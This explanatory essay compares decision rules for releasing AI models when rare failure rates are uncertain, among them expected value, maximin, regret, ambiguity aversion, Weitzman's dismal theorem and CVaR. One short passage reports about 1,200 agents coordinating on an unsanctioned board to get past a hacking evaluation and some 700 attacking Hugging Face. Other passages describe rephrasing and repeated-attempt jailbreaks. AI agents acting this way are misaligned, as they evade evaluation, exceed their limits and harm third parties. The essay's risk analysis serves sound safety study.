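# Tail Risk in AI Deployment Decisions When Failure Rates Are Uncertain

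## The deployment decision and what is unknown about it

An AI company that has trained a new model must decide who may use it, for what, and under which restrictions. The company, and sometimes a regulator, must decide before knowing how often the model will fail badly, because the worst failures are usually too rare to show up in tests. Nuclear operators, airlines and banks face a similar problem. One rule for making such decisions is to weigh each possible harm by its probability. Others are to plan for the worst case, average over the worst few cases, or refuse anything above a fixed limit. Two people who agree on every fact can still reach different decisions if they follow different rules.

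### Deployment, failure and tail risk

Deployment means putting a model to use inside the company, with selected customers or with the public. Internal use counts because a capable model can do damage before it reaches customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for each stage: sandboxes (closed test environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff begin to use a model, and protection against misuse at scale once outsiders have access.

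The failure rate is the probability that one use of the model (a request, a task or a session) produces a specified harmful outcome. The rate means little without a definition of that outcome. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries to estimate the number of incidents, and repeats the calculation under different definitions of failure because the result depends on the definition chosen.

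Severity is how much harm a failure does. Risk combines severity with probability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) takes this definition from the international safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51. Tail risk is the part of the total risk that comes from unlikely, very harmful outcomes.

Two models can make ordinary errors at similar rates but severe errors at different rates. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) used an AI judge to grade the severity of errors by language models that anyone can download. Two models from the French company Mistral made about 155,000 and 146,000 errors per million queries at the lowest of its six severity thresholds, a 6% difference. The figures were 2,503 and 750 near the top of the scale, and 250 and zero at the highest threshold. But the test had only about 4,000 queries, so 250 per million represents a single answer,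 which leaves almost no data for comparing the models on the most severe errors, where the comparison matters most.

### From one request to a billion

Suppose each request has the same probability p of failing, and the result of one request has no bearing on any other. One request passes with probability 1 − p, and n requests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. So

P(at least one failure in n requests) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

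The expected number of failures is simply n × p. For a failure rate of one in a million:

| Requests | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | practically 100% |

The last two columns are easy to confuse, but their values are nearly equal only when n × p is well below 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) works through this same case in a footnote and treats the two as equal at a million requests.

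Popular products handle far more queries than safety tests do. Safety tests typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). By mid-2025, ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, or a million every 35 seconds, based on figures in United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. A thousand-query test would miss a one-in-a-million failure 999 times out of 1,000, and at ChatGPT's volume that failure would then occur about 2,500 times a day.

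Safety training does not necessarily take a model out of this range. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) note that undesirable outputs are often common in freshly trained models, and that later training makes them improbable. Those outputs are then in the tail, where testers stop seeing them but a large enough number of users still will.

The formula assumes independence, which is more questionable than the arithmetic. Jones and colleagues use a more general version in which every query has its own elicitation probability p_i, the chance that the prompt produces the behaviour when the model is sampled once. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p_i). Even if these probabilities vary, the simple formula still holds when users' queries come independently from one large pool, with p as the pool's average.

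Failures are not independent when they share a common cause. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a model never fails and a 1% chance that a hidden flaw makes it fail once in 10,000 requests. Its average failure rate is one in a million, so the expected number of failures in a million requests is one, the same as for a model that fails independently at that rate. But the chance of seeing any failure is about 1% instead of 63%, and if the flaw is present, the company faces about a hundred failures. A company that looks only at the average could not tell the two models apart.

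### What the company does not know

Some of the company's uncertainty is due to chance. Even if it knew that p was exactly one in a million, it could not predict which request would fail. Engineers call this aleatory uncertainty, the kind found in a roll of dice, and further testing does not reduce it.

In practice, the company does not know p either. Uncertainty about the rate itself is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge. Economists and decision theorists use the term "ambiguity" when probabilities are unknown. This uncertainty can be expressed as a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who puts a model's chance of producing inaccurate information between 25% and 50%. In that example, a single figure of 40% would suggest more knowledge than the evaluator has.

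Touzet and colleagues think most of the uncertainty about advanced AI is of this kind. There is little historical data, and outside researchers often cannot examine the models. Developers also train these systems instead of designing them part by part, so they have no blueprint for predicting what a model will do. More evidence can, in principle, narrow the range. The hidden flaw above is another example, because the model either has it or does not, and the 1% represents the company's uncertainty about which is true.

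A system can also fail in ways nobody has thought of. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023), which comes out of work on automated driving, calls this ontological uncertainty and illustrates it with a toy universe. An observer who has only seen two planets builds a model with two planets. Better measurements of their positions would make the model more accurate, but would not correct the assumption that no other planets exist. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, points out that whatever the analyst left out of a risk estimate does not widen its error bars.

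*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this gap is unusually large for AI, and draws a comparison with medicine. A regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and roughly how much harm it does. The regulator still has to estimate how often the drug causes it, but drug trials and established statistical models usually make that possible. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a harder situation, in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign odds to them. The paper argues that frontier AI is harder still, because nobody can list all the possible events.

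They sort possible catastrophes into three categories: those already observed, those imagined but not yet seen, and those nobody has imagined. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probabilities and losses, repeating the process to move events from the unimagined category to the imagined one. This seems a sensible way to lengthen the list of imagined catastrophes, but it does not show how many are still missing. They accept that some of this deeper uncertainty will remain.

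### How failures come about

The same failure rate can have quite different causes, and the cause determines whether more testing would help.

Some failures are random because a language model draws each word, or part of a word, from a probability distribution. The same prompt can therefore get thousands of refusals and then a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues gave 313 undisguised harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always taking the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the lowest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

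An automated judge scored the answers, and at this scale even rare errors matter. By the formula above, a judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of the requests as harmful through false alarms alone. The Olmo figure suggests this judge made fewer such errors. If its false-alarm rate is the same for every model, that rate is at most about two per 100,000 answers, so judge error probably doesn't explain most of Llama's 74%.

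Other failures occur only on rare inputs. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model for which one prompt in 100 million is likely to elicit compliance with a request it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts probably contains no such prompt, while ten billion uses would include about a hundred. If the test set contains none, running it again would not reveal the failure.

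A slight change of wording can be enough to trigger a failure. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst rephrasing.

A deterministic system's failures can look random from outside. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses an image detector that always gives the same response to the same image. Because the images reach it in an unpredictable order, an engineer can model its misses as random with a fixed rate. The rate depends on the mix of images as much as on the detector, so it no longer applies when the mix changes.

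Attackers deliberately change the mix of queries. Getting a harmful answer from Phi-4 takes about a million attempts on average with the original wording of that question, but only about five with the worst rephrasing, and whoever finds that rephrasing can reuse and share it. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes a similar case, in which a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards) fails thousands of times in testing but succeeds after a million attempts in the real world. This example understates the problem if attackers learn from their failures, because Jones and colleagues studied attackers who do not adapt. They also assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. A company has no reason to expect either from a determined attacker. Touzet and colleagues use the term "threat modelling" for risk analysis that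 includes an adversary who intends harm.

Every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so every copy has the same faults. Safety engineers call faults of this type systematic. A design error in a car is systematic because it is present in every car built to that design, unlike a worn part. According to the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, quoted in *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), random hardware failures follow a probability distribution, whereas a systematic failure has a definite cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing or the procedures can remove.

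*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) calls measuring software safety through random failures technically infeasible. This seems too strong for language models, because their outputs do have real randomness. But it is a fair warning against treating a million copies of a model as a million independent trials.

Using one copy of a model to check another gives less protection than it appears to. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that agents built on one model can all fail at the same moment on the same input. Different models also fail on some of the same inputs. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), all 34 models tested got one clinical question wrong, and 33 of them gave an answer in the high-risk category. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*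 (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents running 23 models wrote 48 programs to one specification, and the programs had substantial failures in common. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, which weakens the case for relying on better models to check each other.

Communication between agents also links their failures. The research institute METR found that roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face over six days in July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had traded messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, trying to get past a hacking evaluation. The attacks therefore can't sensibly be counted as 700 independent events.

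### An invented decision

The following example and its numbers are invented to compare the decision rules. A company has a new model and can release it to everyone, release it to selected customers under monitoring, or hold it back. Real companies face similar decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own rules, and that it therefore needed stronger safeguards.

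In the invented case, the company considers three possible outcomes. The table lists the loss from each in arbitrary units, with gains shown as negative losses.

| Outcome | Probability | Full release | Restricted release | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 94% | −100 | −40 | 0 |
| Moderate failure | 5% | 200 | 20 | 0 |
| Catastrophe | 1% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The probabilities cover the whole period of deployment, not a single request. They are the same for both kinds of release, so the example assumes that restricting access reduces the damage from a failure but not its likelihood. In reality, restricting access would probably reduce both. The zeros for holding back ignore the possibility that a competitor releases something similar anyway. The example also assumes that money, injuries and deaths can be put on one scale, which is contestable.

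The 1% figure needs the most care. If each request carried an independent risk of catastrophe, a 1% chance over a billion requests would mean a failure rate of about one in 100 billion requests. The 1% could instead be the company's degree of belief that the model has a hidden flaw that is bound to surface in use. The table would be identical in both cases, but the company would need very different evidence to support the figure. The table also omits failures nobody has thought of. The company could raise the 1% to allow for them, but it would have no data for deciding by how much.

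## Expected harm against the worst case

The company in the hypothetical example has a table of losses and a probability for each outcome, but it still needs a rule for choosing among its three options. Each option is best under at least one of four standard rules.

### What each rule selects

To follow expected value, the company multiplies the loss in each outcome by its probability and adds the results. For full release:

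0.94 × (−100) + 0.05 × 200 + 0.01 × 5,000 = −94 + 10 + 50 = −34

Since gains are negative losses, full release gains 34 on average, restricted release gains 26.6, and holding back gains 0, so the company releases to everyone. Economists usually apply the rule to utility, a measure of how good or bad an outcome is for the person choosing, because losing twice as much money can hurt more than twice as much. The units in the invented table already measure harm and benefit, so using utility leads to the same choice here.

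Maximin uses no probabilities. The company finds the worst outcome of each option (a loss of 5,000, a loss of 1,000 and 0) and picks the least bad, which means holding back. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) quotes a 1950 passage in which the statistician Abraham Wald considered this reasonable when a prior probability distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter".

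Leonard Savage suggested comparing options by their regret instead, which is the difference between an option's loss and the smallest loss that any option would have brought in the same outcome. Under minimax regret, the company chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Outcome | Full release | Restricted release | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Moderate failure | 200 | 20 | 0 |
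| Catastrophe | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 5,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

Minimizing the largest regret also leads the company to hold back, but this choice depends on the size of the benefits. If a benign full release gained 2,000 instead of 100, the largest regret would be 2,000 from holding back and 1,960 from restricted release, so the company would choose restricted release. Under maximin, it would hold back however large the benefit.

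Minimax regret also has the awkward property that an option the company would never take can change its choice among the others. Suppose the original table had a fourth option, release with no safeguards, which gains 2,000 if all goes well and loses 50,000 in a catastrophe. Its regret is so large that the company rejects it. But adding it raises the regret of holding back to 2,000 and that of restricted release to only 1,960, so the company switches from holding back to restricted release.

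Gilboa and Schmeidler's own rule is for a decision maker who has some idea of the probabilities but cannot settle on one set of them. The company lists every probability distribution it finds plausible, works out the expected value of each option under each distribution, and keeps the lowest figure for each option. It then chooses the option whose lowest figure is highest. In symbols, it picks the option f that maximises

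min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

where C is the set of plausible distributions and u is utility. Say the company puts the chance of catastrophe somewhere between 0.5% and 3%. The lowest figures come at 3%, where full release loses 68 and restricted release gains 5.8, so it chooses restricted release. If C contains a single distribution, the rule is just expected value. If C contains every possible distribution, including certain catastrophe, it is maximin.

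### How much the estimate matters

Now raise the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 2%, taking the extra point from the benign case. Full release loses 17 on average and restricted release gains 16.2. With the chance of moderate failure fixed at 5% and the chance of catastrophe written as q, the average gains are:

Full release: 85 − 5,100q

Restricted release: 37 − 1,040q

Full and restricted release have equal expected value at q = 48/4,060, or about 1.18%, and restricted release stops being worthwhile at about 3.56%. A company that follows expected value therefore releases to everyone below 1.18%, restricts access between the two figures and holds back above 3.56%. Evidence about a rare catastrophe is unlikely to distinguish 1% from 1.18%, so two analysts who both use expected value can easily disagree about whether to restrict access. At 4%, both would hold back, as would an analyst who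 uses maximin.

If both catastrophe losses double and the probability stays at 1%, full release loses 16 and restricted release gains 16.6, almost exactly the same result as doubling the probability.

Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the same cut-off points apply to the top of the company's range. The bottom doesn't matter, so a company whose range is 0% to 3% acts like one whose range is 2.9% to 3%. This seems a weakness, because evidence that the model may well be harmless has no effect unless it also lowers the top of the range. The rule also gives a great deal of power to whoever decides which probabilities are plausible.

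### The case for expected value and the attack on maximin

The case for expected value needs at least three premises. The first is that the company can put all the outcomes on one scale. The second is that it can give each outcome a probability, if only as a degree of belief. The third is that its preferences obey independence, meaning that if it prefers option A to option B, it also prefers a lottery between A and some third option C to the same lottery with B in place of A. With some more technical conditions, these premises imply that the company chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. The usual defence of independence is that if C happens, it would have happened whichever lottery the company chose, so it should not affect the choice between A and B.

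People often make the simpler argument that someone who follows the averages comes out ahead in the long run. This works for a bank making thousands of small loans, but less well when one loss can prevent any further decisions. A company that takes an independent 1% chance of ruin with each of 100 releases has a 63% chance of being ruined. The argument from independence is better for catastrophes because it doesn't rely on repetition.

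The best-known attack on maximin is the economist John Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), a review of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, which relies on the rule. Harsanyi imagines someone in New York with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in New York, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago that requires taking a plane that might crash. Because dying in a crash is worse than having a poor job, maximin requires this person to take the New York job, however safe the plane and however good the Chicago job, and would forbid anyone to cross a street for the same reason.

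Harsanyi's underlying objection is that maximin violates continuity. An outcome should influence a decision less as its probability approaches zero, but under maximin its influence never shrinks. The invented company would hold back even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion, giving up an average gain of about 85. Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes leads to sensible choices, but he argues that this happens only where expected utility would lead to choices about as good.

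Rawls did not recommend maximin for everyday life. He thought it suited situations with three features: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above what the safest option guarantees, and could face outcomes that are hard to accept under the other options. The Chicago example lacks the first two, since everyone knows that crashes are rare and the better job is worth a lot. It therefore counts against maximin as a general rule, but is less relevant when the odds really are unknown. Bayesians such as Harsanyi, though, hold that a person can always form some degree of belief, so expected utility still applies.

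The difficulty is where that belief should come from. One old suggestion is to treat outcomes as equally likely when there is no reason to think any of them more likely than the others. In the invented table, this would make the chance of catastrophe one in three. Splitting the benign outcome into "profitable" and "unprofitable" would cut it to one in four, although nothing about the model has changed. Hubin (1980, *Philosophical Studies*) notes that unrestricted use of this principle leads to contradictions. He adds that rejecting it does not make maximin reasonable, because there are other ways of choosing under ignorance.

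For a company deciding on a release, Rawls's condition about gains seems to matter most. The public may care little about losing the model's benefits if they are mostly extra profit. But if they include medical treatments, giving them up is itself a serious harm, and looking only at the worst outcome is much harder to justify.

### Whether it is rational to avoid unknown odds

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an experiment that challenges the premise that people can always act on a single set of probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler give a version with two urns of 100 balls. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black. Urn B also holds red and black balls, but the player doesn't know how many of each. The player bets on a colour from one of the urns and wins $100 if that colour comes up. In experiments, people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A.

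No single set of probabilities fits those choices. Preferring black from A to black from B implies that the player thinks black has less than a 50% chance in B. Preferring red from A implies the same about red, but the two chances in B must add up to 100%.

A range of probabilities does fit. Someone who thinks urn B holds between 40 and 60 black balls can value a bet on either colour at its lowest expected payout, $40, and prefer the $50 that urn A offers. To build a theory on this, Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken independence, requiring it to hold only when the third option in the lottery is free of ambiguity. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which someone who is indifferent between two options finds a mixture of them at least as good as either.

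The new axiom accounts for the value of hedging. A player who tosses a fair coin to decide between red and black in urn B has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The coin toss removes the ambiguity, so the mixed bet can be worth more than either bet alone. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy their axioms chooses as if using the lowest expected utility over some set of probabilities. Their result shows that avoiding unknown odds can be consistent, but it doesn't show that people ought to avoid them or specify which probabilities a company should put in the set.

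Defenders of expected utility can reply that if the coin toss removes the ambiguity for free, the player has no reason to pay extra for urn A. This is a good reply for urns, where the player can bet on either colour, but the company has no such pair of bets. None of its three options does well exactly when the model has a hidden flaw, so it cannot remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin to choose between them.

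A more practical objection is that the odds of harm from holding back may also be unknown. A company that doesn't know what competitors would do, or how much good the model would have done, has a range of estimates for the harm of delay too. If it applies the rule to the risks of release but uses a single comfortable figure for the risks of delay, it has decided against release before comparing the two.

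### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that expected utility theory is too narrow even when the probabilities are known. Under that theory, someone who dislikes gambles must value each extra unit of benefit less than the one before. Buchak thinks two people can value every outcome identically and still reasonably disagree about how much the chance of a bad result should count against the chance of a good one.

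Her rule starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which makes improvements count for less unless they are certain. For full release, with the original probabilities and losses written as negative numbers:

−5,000 + 0.99² × 4,800 + 0.94² × 300 ≈ −30.4

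Restricted release comes out at about +13.5, so the company now prefers it. In effect, the company gives the 1% catastrophe a weight of 1.99%, though it still believes the chance is 1%. If r is zero for every probability below 1, the rule becomes maximin. Conditional value at risk, the subject of the next section, gives extra weight to the worst cases in a different way.

Because Buchak's rule violates independence, a person who follows it can prefer one plan at the outset and another halfway through, and can sometimes do better by refusing free information. Buchak accepts that refusing evidence can be rational when the evidence might mislead. That may be tolerable for someone choosing an investment, but it is uncomfortable in a rule for deciding whether to run another safety test. It is also unclear whose attitude to risk r should describe, because many of the people a catastrophe would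 hurt have no say in the company's choice.

### Precaution and the cost of not deploying

Regulators meet these arguments in the form of the precautionary principle. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes weak and strong versions of it in the magazine Regulation (2002). Under the weakest, which he thinks no reasonable person could reject, uncertainty about a danger is no excuse for ignoring it. Under the strongest, developers may not go ahead until they have shown that their product is safe. He objects that the strong version forbids everything, including regulation and delay, because these also carry risks and nobody can prove them safe.

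The invented table assigns holding back a loss of zero in every case, which guarantees that maximin will favour it. Suppose instead that a competitor fills the gap with a model that has the same flaw, so that holding back leads to a loss of 1,500 in the catastrophe case. Restricted release, with a worst loss of 1,000, then becomes the maximin choice. This change is legitimate if the competitor is real, but any developer can make this argument about its competitors, and a company that wants to release has a motive to believe it.

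Expected value gives a better defence of precaution than maximin does. Waiting is usually easier to undo than releasing, and it gives the company time to learn. If a delay would reveal for certain which of the three outcomes lay ahead, the company could release to everyone in the benign case and hold back otherwise. That plan gains 94 on average, against 34 for full release today, so the delay is worthwhile if it loses less than 60. A test that could detect only the catastrophe would raise the average to 84 and be worth up to 50. A test that could detect neither bad outcome would be worth nothing, and waiting for it would only reduce the expected gain. The case for waiting therefore depends on what tests can detect, which may be little when failures are very rare.

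Sunstein has become more critical of maximin. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he called it an appealing rule whenever probabilities are unknown, and especially important for extremely bad outcomes. In *Maximin* (2019), he calls it in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce well-being. He makes exceptions when the worst case is very bad and not improbable; when it is improbable but so bad that removing it is still worth the cost; when the probabilities have fat tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are much more likely than a bell curve would suggest; or when regulators cannot assign probabilities at all.

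Under the first two conditions, an ordinary cost-benefit comparison already supports removing the worst case, which is close to what Harsanyi said. The dispute is over fat tails and unknown probabilities. Even there, Sunstein hesitates to remove a danger if doing so would also remove very large gains. He points out that new technology can also offer "miracles", which are extraordinary benefits of low or unknown probability. A regulator needs a reason to give unlimited weight to worst cases and none to miracles. The question was still open five years later, when Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, described his closing paragraphs as a "mildly desperate" request for help, especially from decision theorists.

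### When the average has no limit

So far, expected value has been a less cautious rule than maximin, but the economist Martin Weitzman found conditions under which it becomes just as cautious. He was writing about climate change, though he included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of other possible catastrophes of similar size. He thought climate change was the more critical threat, but admitted that this view might be based on little more than intuition.

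Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much people today should give up to guarantee one more unit of consumption about two centuries from now. The answer depends on how poor people might be by then. In a standard model, an extra unit is worth C^(−η) to someone who consumes C, where today's consumption is 1 and η measures risk aversion. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much as it is today if consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth.

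If the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve of known width, the average value of an extra unit of consumption is finite, because disasters become rare faster than they become severe. But nobody knows the width, so it has to be estimated from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the possible widths produces a different curve, known as Student's t. The two curves are almost the same in the middle. In the tails of Student's t, though, the probability falls only as a power of the size of the disaster, while the value of an extra unit rises exponentially, so the average is infinite. More data makes the tails thinner, but the average stays infinite with any finite amount of data.

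Weitzman called the result the dismal theorem. To get a finite answer, he sets a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and ties it to a parameter λ, the value placed on avoiding that death. For one person's life, λ might be about 100 times annual consumption. For the survival of civilisation, it is presumably much larger, but nobody knows by how much. Under the theorem, the amount people should give up grows without limit as λ grows.

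In one of his examples, λ is 1,000, η is 2 and the chance of a life-ending catastrophe is 0.5%. People should then be willing to pay about 83% of everything they consume to remove the risk. In this model the share is qλ/(1 + qλ), where q is the chance of catastrophe. The policy therefore depends almost entirely on λ, which no one can measure. The share is 33% if λ is 100 and 98% if λ is 10,000.

This leads Weitzman to a "generalized precautionary principle" for risks with no credible upper limit on the damage. He also suggests that it may make a separate principle of ambiguity aversion unnecessary, because someone who follows expected utility and admits uncertainty about the distribution's width already has a strong reason to fear unknown odds.

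William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that the choice of distribution matters but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. A later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), shows that fat tails alone are not enough. The harm must also grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, and grow faster than the probability shrinks. Suppose the chance of consumption falling below a level c is proportional to c^k, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. Expected utility becomes infinitely negative only if risk aversion is at least k + 1.

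Nordhaus estimated k from changes in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than 50% made up 1.1% of the observations. His estimates were mostly around 4, but 2.36 (plus or minus 0.75) for falls of more than 70%. If k is 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which he considers higher than people normally show. This evidence is useful for wars and collapsing commodity prices but weaker for global catastrophes, because the rest of the world survived in every case and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia.

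He also argues that ice-core records show that doubling carbon dioxide would cause at most about 12°C of warming, and that a variable with an upper limit cannot produce an infinite average. Weitzman had anticipated this kind of argument, writing that even if temperature has a limit, the damage at very high temperatures is so uncertain that it is unlimited for practical purposes.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) readily concedes that expected harm need not be infinite, since an analyst can always make it finite by cutting off the tail or capping the harm. The result will still be large, and it will depend heavily on where the analyst sets the cutoff or cap. This seems right, and Nordhaus's objections do not really answer it. Nordhaus also seems right that the theorem does not justify unlimited spending, and that someone has to show that a particular risk has the kind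 of tail the theorem requires.

He proposes a test that is more useful to a company than the theorem itself. He imagines planners deciding how close to a fault line people may build. They start with earthquakes expected once a century, then add rarer and larger ones, and check whether the safe distance levels off or keeps growing.

The invented company can do the same with its table. If each further row is a tenth as likely as the one before and five times as harmful, a 0.1% chance of losing 25,000 follows the 1% chance of losing 5,000. The catastrophe rows for full release then add 50, 25, 12.5 and so on to the expected loss, for a total of 100. Full release now has an expected loss of about 16, while restricted release, extended in the same way, has an expected gain of about 16.6. The total is finite, but including outcomes that the first table left out has changed the choice. If each row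 is instead ten times as harmful as the one before, every row adds another 50 and the total grows without limit. Expected value then leads to the same choice as maximin.

What an AI model could do determines which of these patterns fits it. The damage from a limited tool with a few customers may have a credible upper bound, but the damage from a model that could help someone start a pandemic has no obvious one. Weitzman worried less about asteroids because astronomers know something about their orbits and how often they have hit the Earth. Developers have no comparable record for a new kind of model.

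Having time to correct mistakes could offset some of this. Weitzman doubted that it would for the climate, because by his figures about 35% of added carbon dioxide is still in the air after a century. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot take back weights that people have downloaded. The same estimated risk of catastrophe should therefore weigh more heavily against releasing weights than against hosting the model.

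### Extinction as an infinite loss

Some people would leave human extinction out of any table because they consider it infinitely bad. Expected-value calculations break down if it is included as an infinite loss. A one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite loss has the same expected value as a 50% chance, so safeguards that cut the risk a thousandfold would not reduce the expected loss. Holding back also has an infinite expected loss if it leaves some chance of extinction, through a competitor's model or a pandemic that the model might have helped to stop. The company then cannot rank its options by expected loss.

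A decision-maker could instead compare the chances of extinction first and use everything else only to break ties. This ranks the options but brings back the continuity problem. Nordhaus gives the example of an asteroid that would kill everyone unless the world spent $10 trillion to deflect it. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should pay even if the chance of impact is 10^(−1,000,000). He proposes treating extinction as extremely but not infinitely bad, much as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death.

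If the worst-case loss is finite, the company can compare options by how much each one changes the risk. Nordhaus notes that if no policy can prevent the very worst asteroid impacts, they should not affect the choice of policy. Likewise, the company's decision depends on how much its release raises or lowers the chance of extinction, not on the part of that chance that stays the same whatever it does.

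A company that weighs expected harm still has to choose a probability and a size of loss for extinction. If full release adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the expected loss cancels the average gain of 34 units when extinction counts as a loss of 34 million units, or 6,800 times the catastrophe in the table. If the added chance is one in a billion, extinction has to count as a loss of 34 billion units to cancel the same gain. The company would have to choose between those two probabilities without having seen a single case.

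## Averaging over the worst cases: CVaR

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is a measure from finance that averages the losses in the worst few per cent of cases and ignores the rest. It is a compromise between expected value and maximin.

### Value at risk and the losses beyond it

CVaR builds on an older measure, value at risk (VaR). *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defines VaR at 95% as the lowest amount that the loss has a 95% chance of not exceeding. CVaR at 95% is the average of the losses beyond that amount. The paper gives 90%, 95% and 99% as the usual levels.

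For full release in the invented decision, there is a 94% chance of gaining 100 and a 99% chance of losing no more than 200. VaR is therefore 200 at both 95% and 99%, with the 1% chance of catastrophe just beyond the higher cut-off. It would still be 200 if the catastrophe cost 5 million instead of 5,000, so a company that limits only its VaR has no reason to care how bad the catastrophe is. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, point out that VaR at 95% is the smallest loss in the worst 5% of cases, and that it is more natural to ask about the average loss in those cases.

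To find that average for full release, the company fills the worst 5% of cases with the worst outcomes first. The catastrophe takes up one percentage point and moderate failure takes up the other four:

(0.01 × 5,000 + 0.04 × 200) / 0.05 = 58 / 0.05 = 1,160

The same calculation gives 216 for restricted release and 0 for holding back.

Moderate failure has a 5% chance, but only four of those five percentage points fit in the tail. Averaging every loss of 200 or more would cover 6% of cases and give 1,000, while averaging only the losses above 200 would give 5,000. In their first paper, Rockafellar and Uryasev avoid this problem by assuming that losses vary continuously. Acerbi and Tasche's definition counts only the part of the boundary outcome that fits in the tail, as the calculation above does. Rockafellar and Uryasev extended their results to cases like this one in *Conditional value-at-risk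 for general loss distributions* (2002).

### The formula and what it means

Rockafellar and Uryasev's main result is a formula that gives CVaR without finding VaR first. With L as the loss and β as the level (0.95 here), it is

CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / (1 − β) }

The analyst picks a trial threshold t, works out the average amount by which losses exceed it (counting smaller losses as zero), divides by the size of the tail, and adds t. CVaR is the lowest total over all thresholds. For full release, thresholds of 0, 200 and 1,000 give totals of 1,200, 1,160 and 1,800. The lowest total over all thresholds is the 1,160 at a threshold of 200, which is VaR.

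This works because raising t by one unit adds 1 to the total and subtracts 20 times the chance of a loss above t. The total therefore falls as long as that chance is more than 5%, and stops falling when t reaches VaR. If the analyst has a sample of simulated losses, the sample average can replace E. Choosing the best mix of many investments then often becomes a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The invented company doesn't need this for its three options, but it is useful for anyone adjusting thousands of settings at once.

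CVaR can also be read as a worst case over probabilities. CVaR at 95% is the highest expected loss that anyone can produce by changing the stated probabilities, provided that no outcome becomes more than 20 times as likely as before. For full release, this raises the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 20% and gives moderate failure the other 80%:

0.2 × 5,000 + 0.8 × 200 = 1,160

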